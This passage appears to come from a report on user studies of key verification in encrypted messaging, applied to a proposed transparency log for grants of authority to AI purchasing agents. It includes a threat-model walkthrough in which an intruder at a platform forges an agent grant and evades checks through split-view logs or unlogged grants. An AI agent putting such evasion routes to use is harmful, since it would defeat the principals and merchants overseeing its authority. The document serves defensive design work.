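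Designers therefore seem able to largely solve the problem of finding the screen, if they are willing to show everyone a red bar. Yadav, Gosain and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging*, accept the 90% figure but consider it unrealistic to expect people to do the check every time. Nearly all key changes come from reinstalled apps and new phones, so a user who checked every time would find almost every change harmless and might start to ignore the prompts.

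### Comparing the codes

Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, tested how reliably users who reach the screen can compare two codes. The participants were 25 students at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Conditions were favourable, since the students knew the risk, had nothing else to do and had instructions for every step. They checked two matching codes and three mismatched ones with each of six methods. A researcher played the other person, either sitting next to the student or in a different room.

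| Method | Matching codes rejected | Mismatched codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, QR code | 0% | 1% |
| Side by side, image | 0% | 3% |
| Side by side, digits | 0% | 3% |
| Apart, digits read out on a call | 0% | 26% |
| Apart, image sent by text message | 19% | 13% |
| Apart, digits sent by text message | 23% | 40% |

Distance made the task much harder. A student who received the code by text message had to memorise part of it, switch to the messaging app, compare the codes and switch back. The 1% for QR codes represents one student, who reported a match after the app showed that the codes did not match.

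The 40% in the last row is an average of three very different tests. Students accepted 60% of the codes that differed in one digit, 52% of those that differed in one block of digits, and 7% of those that were completely different. (For codes read out on a call, the figures were 37%, 29% and 13%.) An operator that simply plants its own key produces a completely different code, so 7% is the more relevant figure for an ordinary attack.

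To get a near match, an attacker has to alter the text message that carries the code or search for a key whose code looks similar. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) estimates how much computation the search takes. WhatsApp and Signal divide their 60 digits into twelve blocks of five, and half of the blocks depend on the key that the attacker is imitating. Matching five of those six blocks takes about 2⁹⁵ hash computations, because the apps deliberately repeat the hash 5,200 times for each code. That is 100,000 times fewer than matching all six would take, but still an enormous number for an attack on one conversation.

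The same study had 162 people compare codes of 20, 40 or 60 digits. Each person saw twenty pairs: twelve were identical, four differed in a single block and four were unrelated. People rarely rejected identical codes at any length, but they missed significantly more of the single-block differences when the codes were longer. So although a longer code is harder to forge, people are also more likely to miss a forgery that nearly matches.

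Mismatches made up three in every five comparisons in Shirvanian and colleagues' experiment and eight in twenty in the 2023 study. A real user might go years without seeing one and would probably pay less attention, so error rates outside a laboratory are likely to be higher.

Two people also have two chances to make a mistake. If either accepts a false code, the attacker can keep reading what that person sends. Shirvanian and colleagues calculate that the 40% error rate for one person becomes 64% for a pair. With a completely different code, the same calculation raises the rate from 7% to about 14%. Both figures assume that the two people make their mistakes independently and that someone who notices a mismatch doesn't tell the other, although they presumably would.

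### Understanding a mismatch

Even a correct comparison helps only if people know what the result means. In Vienna, three of the seven students who compared the keys properly decided that the app was broken. One participant asked, "Well great, and now what?" Signal showed them that verification had failed, but not why this mattered or what they should do.

Schröder and colleagues think the only valid response is to uninstall the app, because the attacker controls the server that hands out keys. Eleven students said they would do that, though possibly out of annoyance rather than understanding. Eight would have contacted Bob some other way, which is close to what Apple now advises. Others would have restarted the app, disconnected the phone from the internet or run a virus scan.

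Better explanations help somewhat. In 2019, Wu and colleagues rewrote Signal's screens to explain how likely an attack was, how long the check would take and what each result meant. Half of the people who used the new version understood what the check was for, compared with 16% of those who used the original. The share who understood what a mismatch meant rose from 28% to 56%.

### The case for not checking

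Wu and colleagues also questioned whether most people should check at all. As Fischer and colleagues summarise the argument, attacks are rare and comparing codes takes effort, so an ordinary user can reasonably skip the check even if they understand the threat and the procedure. On this view, the low rates of checking partly result from sensible decisions, and more education would not change them much.

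The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that somebody is attacking a conversation, *d* the chance that a check exposes the attack, *h* the harm that the user avoids as a result and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

- *p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

Suppose a check takes eight minutes and exposes nine in ten attacks, and the user values their time at €15 an hour, so *c* is €2. If the chance of an attack is one in a million, checking is worthwhile only if an attack would do more than €2.2 million of harm. For a journalist whose chance is one in a thousand, the threshold is about €2,200. If only three in seven people who see a mismatch recognise an attack, as in Vienna, both thresholds more than double. All these values except the Vienna figure are invented, but no plausible values would make the check worthwhile for someone arranging a dinner.

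Users face other obstacles besides time. Fassl and Krombholz studied the procedure in 2023 through autoethnography, recording and analysing their own experience. According to Fischer and colleagues, the biggest obstacles were mental effort, forgetfulness and social awkwardness. Asking a friend to read out sixty digits can suggest that something is wrong, or make the person asking seem a little odd.

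There is some evidence that people make the same choice at work. In 2011 Gutmann asked two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, about the keys of SSH, a tool for logging in to other computers. According to the 2023 study of code lengths, staff could not recall or find a record of any user verifying a server's key through a separate channel.

The weakest part of the argument is the value of *p*, because nobody knows how often operators plant keys. Yadav and colleagues concede that proof of such attacks is hard to obtain but expect somebody to exploit the weakness eventually. The inequality also includes only the benefit to the person who checks. Since the possibility of a check helps deter operators from attacking anyone, each user has a reason to leave the checking to others, and everybody ends up with less protection than they would choose as a group.

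Herzberg and colleagues proposed a compromise in a 2020 review. People at high risk would get a stricter mode that blocks messages until they complete the check, and everyone else could carry on as before. This puts the effort where *p* and *h* are largest, but it depends on people knowing that they are at risk. Both people must also do the check, so a journalist who turns the mode on can't hear from a source until the source has compared codes too. The source may be in a hurry, frightened or unaware of any risk.

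An automatic check lowers *c* instead. Ten seconds of tapping costs about 4 cents at the same hourly rate, which lowers the threshold for the one-in-a-million user from €2.2 million to about €46,000. Many people would still be right to skip the check.

### Emma's credit card

Fischer and colleagues studied how people react to WhatsApp's version of this shorter check. They interviewed 16 people living in Germany, who ran the check on their own Android phones. The researchers didn't explain key transparency beforehand, because WhatsApp's users normally come across the feature without an explanation.

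In the task, each participant imagined meeting their best friend Emma for coffee. Emma gave them her new phone number on a slip of paper and left without her bag. The participant added the number to their contacts and messaged Emma about the bag. A researcher replied as Emma, asking for the number of the black credit card in her wallet so that she could book flights that night. Before sending it, the participant had to verify the encryption, with instructions on exactly where to tap.

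The researchers recruited eight participants from or through their friends and relatives, and the other eight through university mailing lists and flyers. The participants were 20 to 62 years old, with a median age of 27.5, and included students, teachers, nurses, accountants and office administrators. The researchers excluded anyone whose work or studies focused on IT security. They acknowledge that the group was probably better educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population, and that people in other countries might react differently. The last four interviews produced no new themes.

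A sample like this can show that a misunderstanding exists but not how common it is. If one user in ten held a mistaken belief, 16 randomly chosen people would include at least one person who held it about 81% of the time. A belief that one interviewee expressed could be held by 2% of WhatsApp's users or by 25%.

### Safer, no different or less safe

Running the check did not change how secure most participants thought WhatsApp was. Some suspected it did nothing. One found it too fast to be secure, and another described an animation that "pretends to be quickly calculating something". A third pointed out that they had not entered a password or done anything else to prove who they were. An automatic check is meant to require no effort, but these participants trusted it less for that reason.

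Others felt a little safer. One liked the green symbol and the lock. Another felt somewhat reassured but still wouldn't have sent passwords or card numbers. Fischer and colleagues see a risk of overconfidence here, because a successful check doesn't rule out a stolen phone, an unprotected backup or a flaw in the app.

A few participants felt less safe than before. WhatsApp encrypts every chat from the start and displays a notice about it at the top of each new one, but some thought they had just switched the encryption on. "I had the feeling this was always on," one said, and another concluded that all their earlier messages had gone out unencrypted. One participant remembered the notice as an instruction to turn encryption on. Another was unsettled to learn that the option existed and wondered what else they had missed in the settings.

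Many participants who thought WhatsApp unsuitable for sensitive information said they would phone or email instead, which Fischer and colleagues consider less secure against most threats. A check that makes people doubt WhatsApp's encryption could therefore push them towards an unencrypted channel.

Some participants in the task also feared attacks that the check doesn't cover. One said they would have phoned Emma first to make sure that the request really came from her. Another asked what the check would prove if somebody had stolen her SIM card. If a stranger registers Emma's number, their entry in the log can be consistent, and the check will pass. A request for card details from a new number looks much more like a common fraud than an attack by WhatsApp's operator, so hearing Emma's voice was the better defence against the likelier threat.

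### How often to check, and what to do about a failure

Participants didn't know whether they had to run the check before every message, occasionally, or only once. One said they would not do it each time they wrote to Emma. The check has to be repeated whenever a contact's key changes, but the app didn't explain this, and its notifications of key changes were off by default.

Some participants also said they would not know what to do if the check failed, and the researchers write that the right response is not obvious. They recommend that WhatsApp run the check in the background and show a message only when it detects a likely attack, with advice that people can act on. Browser makers similarly spent years reducing false alarms and rewriting the text of their warnings about unsafe websites.

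### What the two kinds of study can establish

The experiments measured how often people succeeded or failed, and the researchers in Vienna carried out real attacks on their participants. Fischer and colleagues instead interviewed people about what they thought while nothing was wrong, so they cannot say how many WhatsApp users would notice an attack or whether the automatic check works better or worse than comparing codes. The experiments were also done when fewer people knew about encryption. In interviews from 2017 that Fischer and colleagues cite, hardly anyone knew that WhatsApp encrypted messages end to end. In their own interviews, everyone had heard the term, and almost everyone mentioned it without prompting.

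Despite these differences, people in both kinds of study drew the wrong conclusion from a security screen. In Vienna, students thought that tapping "Accept" had verified Bob, and in Germany, participants thought that opening a page had started the encryption. Both groups also used a person's identity in place of the key, or wanted to. The length of the codes is therefore unlikely to be the only problem.

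Whether participants were given an explanation may account for part of the difference in trust. In the 2017 experiment, people who had read the slides about keys gave much higher trust ratings to Viber, which most participants had never heard of. Fischer and colleagues gave no explanation and saw little change in trust. They suggest that people might trust a service more if they understood that outsiders could monitor it, but they didn't test this.

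Neither kind of study shows how often people start a check unprompted. The experimenters asked participants to verify, and Fischer and colleagues told theirs which menu to open. The studies do indicate that most people can't find or complete a manual check without specific guidance, and that people who can run an automatic check don't necessarily know what it has checked.

### Checks that run in the background

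None of these studies covered Apple's or Signal's check, and Fischer and colleagues call for research on other versions of key transparency. A background check removes two of the three failures, because users don't have to find a screen or compare digits. They may still fail to understand the warning, as almost half did even with Wu's redesigned screens.

In a later study, which Yadav and colleagues describe, Vaziripour and colleagues came closer to automation by modifying Signal to verify keys through people's social media accounts. Users found this convenient, but many were sceptical because they didn't trust the social media companies. People may accept software doing the checking and still care who runs it. One of Fischer's interviewees seemed content to leave the matter entirely to others, trusting that the consumer protection agency would hear about any problem.

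Owner monitoring also requires a different decision from the one tested in the experiments. The students in Vienna had to decide whether a key belonged to Bob, while a user whose phone finds an unknown key in their own entry has to decide whether it belongs to them. That should be easier, because people know more about their own devices than about a friend's, but they also forget old tablets and sign in on borrowed laptops. The experiments described here don't show how many users would recognise that a key isn't theirs, or what they would do next.

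The answer will depend heavily on false alarms. Suppose that each year one user in 100 gets a false alarm, because of an outage or a forgotten device, and one in a million is attacked. There would be 10,000 false alarms for every real warning, so a user who ignored every warning would almost always be right. Reducing false alarms to one user in 10,000 would still leave 100 for every real warning.

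An experiment could measure part of this. Researchers could give volunteers a messaging account for a few months, let them add and replace devices as usual, and during that time add to some accounts a key that the volunteers had not created. They could then count how many volunteers noticed the warning, how many recognised that the key wasn't theirs, and how many told somebody who could act on it.

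## What a log of agents' authority would contain

An owner checking a log of grants would have to recognise a permission, which has more parts than the key an owner has to recognise in a messaging log. Nobody appears to run a log of grants yet, but several proposals from 2026 define most of the pieces, and messaging designs can supply the rest.

### The grant record

Suppose Lindholm, a furniture maker, lets a purchasing agent buy timber and fittings for 30 days, up to €5,000 in total. The agent runs on a procurement platform, which issues the grant. The record could look like this:

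| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grant number | 1 |
| Principal | Lindholm, with its company registration number |
| Agent key | The public key whose private half the agent holds |
| Scope | Buy timber and fittings, up to €5,000 in total |
| Validity | From 1 March to 31 March, both at 00:00 |
| Right to delegate | None |
| Issuer | The procurement platform, with its signature |
| Approval | Lindholm's own signature, if the system requires one |
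| Status | Active |

*Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) specifies a delegation record with counterparts for most of these fields. A missing limit makes the whole record invalid, so anyone who grants unlimited spending has to write that in the record. Amounts are whole numbers in the smallest unit of a named currency, so Lindholm's limit would be 500000 euro cents. Software that enforces the limit must refuse purchases in any other currency, so the agent couldn't buy from a supplier that charges in dollars.

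The right to delegate is the number of times that agents may still pass the authority on. For Lindholm's agent it is zero. Suppose it were one, and the agent passed its full authority to two helper agents. Each helper's grant would be no wider than the original, but together they could spend €10,000, twice the original limit. Pidlisnyi therefore applies the limit to the combined spending of all agents under the original grant. The enforcing software has to reserve the amount of each purchase against that limit before the order goes out.

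Enforcing a spending limit requires a running total of purchases, which a grant log doesn't include. A merchant who looks up Lindholm's grant can see the €5,000 limit but not that the agent spent €4,800 elsewhere an hour ago. Someone who sees every payment, such as the platform or Lindholm's bank, has to keep that total.

The log's designer must also decide whose signature makes a grant valid. If the platform's signature is enough, Lindholm needs no key of its own, but anyone who breaks into the platform can issue grants in Lindholm's name. The principal signs the grant in Pidlisnyi's example. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) also relies on the user's signature, and requires the signed receipt to be in an append-only log before the agent starts running. If the firm must sign, losing its key would leave it unable to approve anything, as with CONIKS's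 strict accounts.

In the April version of the proposal, Nelson claimed that the user's signature "removes the operator as a trusted third party", but in the June version Nelson claimed only that it reduces reliance on the operator. The later wording is more accurate because the user still has to trust the program that displays the grant for signing.

A key identifies an agent but not the software behind it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code that later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under existing systems, its credentials stay valid. Zhou's certificates contain a hash of the agent's full list of tools, so any change to the list invalidates them. Nelson's receipts include a commitment to the state of the model and a hash of the operator's instructions. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney,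 Narajala and colleagues, 2026) requires a new registration whenever an agent's software changes.

A grant log could follow these examples, but it would raise more false alarms. If the platform updated its agents every week, Lindholm would have to approve the same 30-day grant about five times, and nearly all the resulting alerts would be for harmless updates. A separate log of software versions would keep these updates out of the list the firm has to watch.

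In Lindholm, the record of a revoked grant stays in the log and its status changes permanently. In Pidlisnyi's draft, revoking a grant also revokes every grant that agents have made under it. A final signed record confirms that all these revocations are complete, because a partial revocation would otherwise look the same as a complete one.

### Who takes which role

| Grant log | Messaging | Task |
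|---|---|---|
| Issuer (the platform) | Directory operator | Records grants and signs each root |
| Principal (Lindholm) | Account owner | Compares the grants in its name with those it made |
| Relying party (a merchant) | Contact | Checks the grant before accepting an order |
| Agent | One of the owner's devices | Holds a private key and signs orders |
| Auditor | Auditor | Checks that the log changes only as permitted and has one version |

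Of the parallels with key transparency, the one between agent and device is the weakest. Bob's phone also monitors his entry in the log, whereas Lindholm's purchasing agent has information only about its own grant and may itself be the source of the problem. The firm therefore needs separate software to monitor the log, with its own list of the grants staff have approved.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes a log for the Agent Transfer Protocol, a proposed protocol for traffic between agents. The platform that creates an agent also runs the log and signs every entry, and nobody else may submit one. This stops an agent from forging or omitting its own records, whereas key transparency exists to catch a dishonest operator. In Hood's design, the platform, as operator, has the most freedom to cheat. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could register an agent that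 doesn't exist, backdate entries or show different logs to different people.

### Filing grants by principal or by agent

The platform could file each grant under the agent's key. A merchant who receives an order would then look up the key that signed it and see what the agent is allowed to do. Hood's log and the one Courtney and colleagues describe both use an identifier for each agent in roughly this way.

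Lindholm would gain little from such an index. The platform would file a false grant under the intruder's key, which Lindholm can't look up because it has never seen it. To find the grant, the firm would have to read the entire log, as with web certificates. Merchants could also learn too much from the index. If one agent buys for forty firms, any merchant who looks up that agent could learn the names of all forty.

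Filing grants by principal puts every grant in Lindholm's name in one place, where the firm's software can read them. Merchants can use the same index, because an agent already has to tell them whom it is buying for. But a merchant who could read all the grants would see Lindholm's other agents, their budgets and perhaps the names of competing suppliers.

The platform therefore needs to show Lindholm the whole list and each merchant only one grant. It also can't copy the messaging rule that a new key replaces the old one. A firm with 200 agents has 200 grants in force at once, and a new grant for the sales department must not cancel the one for purchasing. A second, smaller hash tree for each principal would solve both problems:

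- firm's root = the root of a tree over all of the firm's grants
- main tree = one leaf for each firm, containing a commitment to that firm's root
- signed root = the platform's signature over the root of the main tree

Lindholm's software downloads the firm's grants and recomputes the firm's root. A merchant receives one grant, with the hashes that connect it to the firm's root and that root to the signed root. If the log covers a million firms and this one has 200 grants, the proof needs about 20 + 8 = 28 hashes, or 896 bytes, plus the data that opens the firm's leaf. The merchant can estimate how many grants the firm has from the length of the proof. But if each grant's hash includes a random number, the merchant can't test guesses about what the other grants contain.

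Merchants accept only grants that lead to the firm's root, and Lindholm sees everything under that root, so within one version of the log, Lindholm can see any false grant that a merchant would accept. An operator could still add a grant and remove it an hour later. To prevent this, an auditor has to check that each firm's list keeps its old entries. If the platform hashes a grant's status separately from the rest of the record, the auditor can do this without reading any grants, though it will learn how many grants are under each unnamed leaf.

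The platform can hide the firms' names from outsiders with the private index that messaging logs use, but some information still leaks. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that registering even a bare hash reveals that something happened at a certain time. They suggest giving a party a different identifier for each service it deals with, so that outsiders can't link its activities. In a grant log, that would mean splitting Lindholm's entry into several, and the firm's software would need a record of all of them.

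The agent can also send the proof with its order, which saves the merchant a query and keeps the log's operator from learning where the firm shops. Hood provides for proofs of this kind, as do Courtney and colleagues. But a proof sent this way can be out of date. If merchants accept proofs up to a day old, a grant that Lindholm revokes at noon may keep working until noon the next day.

### A second grant in Lindholm's name

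On 10 March, an intruder in the platform's systems creates grant number 2. The grant names Lindholm as the principal, contains the key of the intruder's agent and allows purchases of power tools up to €5,000. The platform's signature is enough to make it valid. The platform publishes a new root every five minutes, and Lindholm's software checks the firm's list every hour.

Suppose first that the false grant enters the log in the ordinary way:

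1. At 09:00 the intruder creates the grant, and at 09:05 it is in the log.
2. At 09:10 the intruder's agent orders power tools for €4,900. The merchant looks up the grant and finds it in Lindholm's list, so the check passes.
3. The auditor sees that one list has grown by one entry, which the rules permit, and signs the root.
4. At 10:00 Lindholm's software finds a grant that nobody at the firm approved and raises an alarm.

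If somebody at Lindholm reacts before the merchant ships the tools, the merchant can cancel the order. But Lindholm doesn't know which merchant to call, because the log records the grant and not the purchases. To find out, the firm needs the platform's record of who looked up grant 2, which may not exist if the agent carried its own proof. The firm also needs a way to revoke the grant without the platform's help, since the intruder may still be inside. In a dispute, the platform can claim that someone at Lindholm requested the grant, a defence that CONIKS's default accounts also left open.

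The intruder could avoid Lindholm's check by showing grant 2 only to the merchant. This takes more access, because the intruder has to sign two roots for the same epoch. A platform can make this harder by keeping its signing key apart from its other systems, as WhatsApp does. If the intruder succeeds, the merchant's proof leads to a validly signed root, but Lindholm's software finds only grant 1 when it checks at 10:00.

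As in messaging, somebody has to compare the two roots, and a merchant who deals with Lindholm twice a year has little reason to do so. Merchants would be safer if they required an outside auditor's signature on every root. If the auditor is honest, the intruder's second root would lack that signature and the merchant would reject the order. Hood's draft allows for outside witnesses who countersign roots, but leaves the procedure to a future version, so merchants who follow the current draft can't yet rely on a witness to rule out a second root.

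Merchants would also have to refuse grants that have not yet reached the log. If their software accepted "pending" grants, as WhatsApp's app accepts pending keys, the intruder could have grant 2 reported as pending long enough to place an order, without ever logging it.

If the merchant never consults the log, the intruder doesn't need to change it. The merchant checks the platform's signature on grant 2, finds it valid and ships the tools. Lindholm's software finds nothing wrong that day or later, and the auditor signs every root. The firm learns about the purchase when the invoice arrives. It can then show that its list for 10 March contained no such grant, which may help it refuse to pay but doesn't recover the tools.

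Some designs leave out the lookup on purpose. *HDP*, a protocol for recording which human authorised a chain of agents, lets anyone verify the chain offline with the issuer's public key and a session identifier. This is quick and works even when every server is down. But if an intruder stole the issuer's private key, a merchant would have no log to check a forged but correctly signed authorisation against.

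Hood's draft requires the recipient's software to reject any agent that relies on the draft's log if the agent's founding document doesn't give the log's address. Chrome has a similar rule for web certificates. The draft's rule protects only merchants whose software applies it, and there is no dominant software for accepting orders from agents, as there is for browsing the web.

### What the published proposals would log

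Nelson's is the published proposal closest to a grant log. Most of the others would record which agents exist or what they have done.

| Proposal | What it would log | Grants included? | Lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, March 2026 | Hashes of what agents send and receive, with the parties' certificates | No | Research paper |
| Courtney and colleagues, April 2026 | Registration and revocation of agents, by domain and software version | No | 15 October 2026 |
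| Kuehlewind and Birkholz, May 2026 | Consequential conversations, actions, delegations and changes of permission | Yes, alongside actions | 19 November 2026 |
| Hood, May 2026 | Creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of agents | No | 27 November 2026 |
| Nelson, June 2026 | A user's signed scope and time window, with commitments to instructions and model | Yes | 15 December 2026 |
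| Pidlisnyi, July 2026 | Nothing in a public log; it defines signed grants and signed receipts for actions | Signed but not logged | 19 January 2027 |

Courtney and colleagues open with a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and can't tell whether the invoicing agent belongs to the supplier. Their log would help with that, but it would not show whether the payment agent's own firm had allowed it to send the money. They limit the registration authority to the question "Who are you?" and leave judgements about an agent's conduct to other services.

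The five events in Hood's draft likewise describe an agent's existence. A platform may also log the certificates that other software uses to enforce an agent's scope, which would make the log more like a record of grants, but the draft doesn't require this.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz cover grants most fully, in two kinds of record. A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, for what and until when. In their example, an agent lets a sub-agent send email until 10:30. An authorisation transition record shows a permission before and after a change, for example when a user's approval extends calendar access from read-only to read and write. A log of only these two kinds would be a grant log. Their architecture also records prompts, approvals and tool calls, so that an auditor can reconstruct how a user's request led to an action. One use case is a procurement agent, much like Lindholm's,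 that manages orders for weeks while its permissions change.

Zhou's ledger records agents' interactions but not grants of authority, which are in the certificates. Each record contains hashes of the input and output, so the ledger reveals no content, but investigators can later check disclosed documents against it. In the prototype, adding a record took 0.448 milliseconds, and checking 100,000 records took about three and a half seconds on an Apple M2 computer, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A bigger concern is that one organisation runs the ledger, and Zhou assumes that it won't leave records out.

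Each of Pidlisnyi's receipts refers to the one before it, but the draft acknowledges that without an external log, this doesn't prove that the set of receipts is complete. Similarly, Lindholm can verify a signed grant that somebody shows it, but it can't tell from the signature how many other grants exist.

### Web certificates as the model

The proposals borrow mainly from Certificate Transparency. Hood takes the log's tree from Certificate Transparency's second version and the receipts from SCITT, an IETF framework for logging signed statements about supply chains. Courtney and colleagues also build on SCITT, as do Kuehlewind and Birkholz. Zhou names a log like Certificate Transparency as one alternative to the single trusted operator.

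None of them appears to build on key transparency. Hood makes every entry public by design, and anyone can read Courtney and colleagues' log without signing in. Their records can include a company identifier, which would let an outside service group agents by owner, but Lindholm would have to trust that service to find every entry. Messaging logs avoid this problem by giving each owner one fixed place to look.

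An operator smaller than WhatsApp can run a transparent directory. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public server for the keys of age, a file encryption tool. The server uses the same kind of log as the database that protects software packages in the Go programming language, with added protection for users' privacy. Valsorda added the transparency features in fewer than 500 lines of code. A grant log would need more code, since a principal has many grants and each can expire or be revoked.

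### How far the proposals have got

Five of the six proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit. The IETF has not endorsed them, and each expires after six months unless its author posts a new version. The key transparency drafts, by comparison, have their own working group.

The agent drafts are also still changing. Nelson's went from version 3 to version 10 in seven weeks. Hood's leaves open how a platform replaces its signing key and how logs on different platforms work together. One step in Hood's draft also looks circular, because a log entry has to include the agent's identifier, but the platform computes that identifier from a document that already contains the receipt for the entry.

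Pidlisnyi has published working software in three programming languages. As of 18 July 2026, the released versions signed only four of the draft's seven limits (scope, spending, depth of delegation and time) and produced records in an older format. The draft says that tests among the project's own programs don't show that anyone outside the project has implemented or adopted it.

Identity records have the clearest evidence of deployment. The domain registrar GoDaddy runs a service based on the Agent Name Service and says that every registered agent has an entry in its transparency log. GoDaddy estimates that reusing its existing certificate systems saved about three months of engineering. In December 2025, it announced a marketplace where people can find agents verified in this way (GoDaddy, 2025). At least one other company, MuleSoft, has connected its products to the service, and *Register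 Agents with GoDaddy ANS* explains how customers of MuleSoft's API Manager can register and verify their agents.

If the agent ran on Lindholm's own domain, such an entry would let a merchant who received an order confirm the agent's connection to Lindholm, but not its €5,000 limit. Since the agent runs on a procurement platform, the verified domain would probably be the platform's. The record can name Lindholm as the platform's customer, but that alone doesn't prove that Lindholm agreed. Courtney and colleagues suggest that the customer show its agreement by signing a credential that authorises the platform to register agents on its behalf. The credential is a kind of grant, but it goes into a profile document that the platform hosts for each agent, so Lindholm would have no single list of such credentials to check.

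## Where the messaging evidence carries over to agents, and where it does not

To argue from messaging services to a grant log, somebody would need six premises:

1. The party to fear is the one that issues the bindings.
2. The owner of a binding can recognise a false one.
3. Somebody checks.
4. The check comes soon enough to limit the damage.
5. A correct binding secures whatever people then do with it.
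6. Bindings are fewer than the events they govern, and reveal less.

If all six hold for agents as they do for a well-run messaging log, logging grants but not actions makes sense. Nobody has run a grant log, so the tests below rely on inference as well as published work on agents and web certificates.

### A forged grant and a mistaken one

Fischer and colleagues list six threats to a WhatsApp message. Key transparency helps against only one of them, a malicious or compromised operator.

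A forged grant fits this pattern, because an intruder at the procurement platform can create a grant in the name of Lindholm, the furniture maker, much as a messaging operator can plant a key. Web certificates provide a real example of a faulty issuer. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare, which uses that address for a service that looks up website names. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports Fina's explanation that it entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Outsiders could find the certificates because they were in public logs.

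The premise fails when the principal makes the mistake. Suppose a buyer at Lindholm receives what looks like a routine renewal request and approves a grant for an intruder's agent. The grant is genuine, so every comparison with the log succeeds. Certificate logs have the same limitation, and Cloudflare tells customers that its log monitoring does not detect phishing.

Payment protocols depend heavily on this moment of approval. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, a mandate is a signed authorisation. A user who will be absent during the purchase signs an open mandate, which sets limits and contains the agent's public key. An open mandate is therefore close to a grant. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular purchase. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analyse version 0.2 of AP2 in *Beyond the Mandate*. One of their security requirements is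 that the approval screen show the mandate faithfully, but they don't assume that the mandate's limits express what the user wanted.

Users can also grant too much without anyone tricking them. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents leaves the limits out of its mandates. The protocol's software accepts these mandates because an empty list of limits can't produce a violation. That sample is for purchases the user confirms in person. The sample for absent users does set an amount range and a list of allowed payees. But a developer who adapted the first sample for unattended shopping could produce mandates that are valid and correctly signed but have no limits.

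A log might help more with this mistake than it would in messaging, because a grant, unlike a key, can be too broad, and someone other than the signer may notice. Lindholm's software could send the finance manager every new grant that exceeds €10,000 or has no end date. This idea is untested, and a household with a shopping agent has no finance manager to send the grants to.

### Comparing keys and comparing scopes

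Bob's phone can check whether a key is his by comparing two strings of bytes, but to judge whether an agent's scope, such as "timber and fittings, up to €5,000", is right, somebody has to know what the firm wanted to buy.

If the firm kept its own list of approved grants, its software would not need to make this judgement. It would raise an alarm only about entries that aren't on the list. Apple's devices do something similar with their encrypted record of a user's devices. Cloudflare does it for web certificates, and its experience is the closest available evidence of how well such a list works.

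Cloudflare used to email customers whenever a certificate for their domain appeared in a public log. Many of these were routine renewals that Cloudflare itself had ordered. One customer disabled the feature on every site and wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, describe the filter that Cloudflare then built:

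1. Cloudflare generates a new key pair for each certificate and stores a hash of the public key.
2. It orders the certificate, and the certificate authority enters it in a public log.
3. The alerting system reads the log entry and hashes the public key in it.
4. If the hash is on Cloudflare's list, the system stays silent. Otherwise it emails the customer.

The alerting system already used another identifier, but the system that ordered certificates could compute it only after it received the finished certificate. By then the certificate authority had logged a preliminary version, which would have triggered a false alarm. To avoid false alarms, a firm would likewise have to record each grant of authority to an agent before the platform logged it.

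Lindholm's list would also need to hold a hash of each whole grant, not just the agent's public key. The public key is enough for Cloudflare because nobody else has the private key. But an intruder at the platform could log a second grant for the public key of Lindholm's genuine agent, with a limit of €50,000, and a list of keys would still show a match. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT about its own system, describes this kind of hash for payments. It covers the payer, payee, amount, currency and other details, and changing any of them changes the hash.

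If such a list is stored where the platform cannot alter it, software can detect a forged grant as automatically as a phone detects a planted key. Somebody still has to judge what the scope means, but only once, when approving the grant, and that person should know what the agent is for. If they misread the scope, every later check against the list will accept the mistaken grant.

Keeping such a list in order is hard. Cloudflare runs both certificate logs and a monitoring service, yet it missed Fina's certificates for more than eighteen months. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. Its filtering was inadequate for the number of certificates it handled, and the alerts were so noisy that Cloudflare hadn't turned them on for all its own domains. It learned of the problem from a public mailing list in September 2025, after its staff had misjudged two direct reports.

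### Who checks, and who can refuse

The user studies give little reason to expect that people will check by hand. A firm is better placed than most messaging users because its software can automatically compare two lists every hour, but someone still has to set this up. Cloudflare leaves its certificate alerts off by default, and customers have turned them on for more than 650,000 domains. Without the total number of domains, that figure doesn't show what share of owners monitor the logs.

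The larger difference is that a merchant or bank could refuse any grant that isn't in the log, while a messaging app generally sends the message whatever the log contains. WhatsApp puts a new key into use before logging it, and an iPhone that finds an error warns Alice but leaves the decision to her.

Many web browsers already refuse a certificate without proof that it is in at least two public logs. Most programs that look up website names don't require this proof, which is why Cloudflare called the discovery of Fina's certificates "a lucky one". Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs, and any such program that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

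If every merchant refused unlogged grants, an intruder would have to log a false grant, where Lindholm could find it. Researchers already expect relying parties to do some checking. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires an authorisation system to validate every action against the agent's identity and its authority at the time of the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists verification by counterparties as one purpose of agent credentials. Neither passage calls for a log, but a merchant's software that already checks a credential could check an inclusion proof in the same step.

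Merchants may not want to refuse orders made under unlogged grants, because they would lose the sales. Whether accepting such an order is riskier depends on who has to pay for fraud. Banks and payment companies may be more willing to refuse, since they see fraud across many merchants. In AP2, the company that holds the user's payment details verifies the payment mandate before it issues a payment token. If that company also required a log entry, an unlogged grant would be useless at every merchant that relied on the company for payment.

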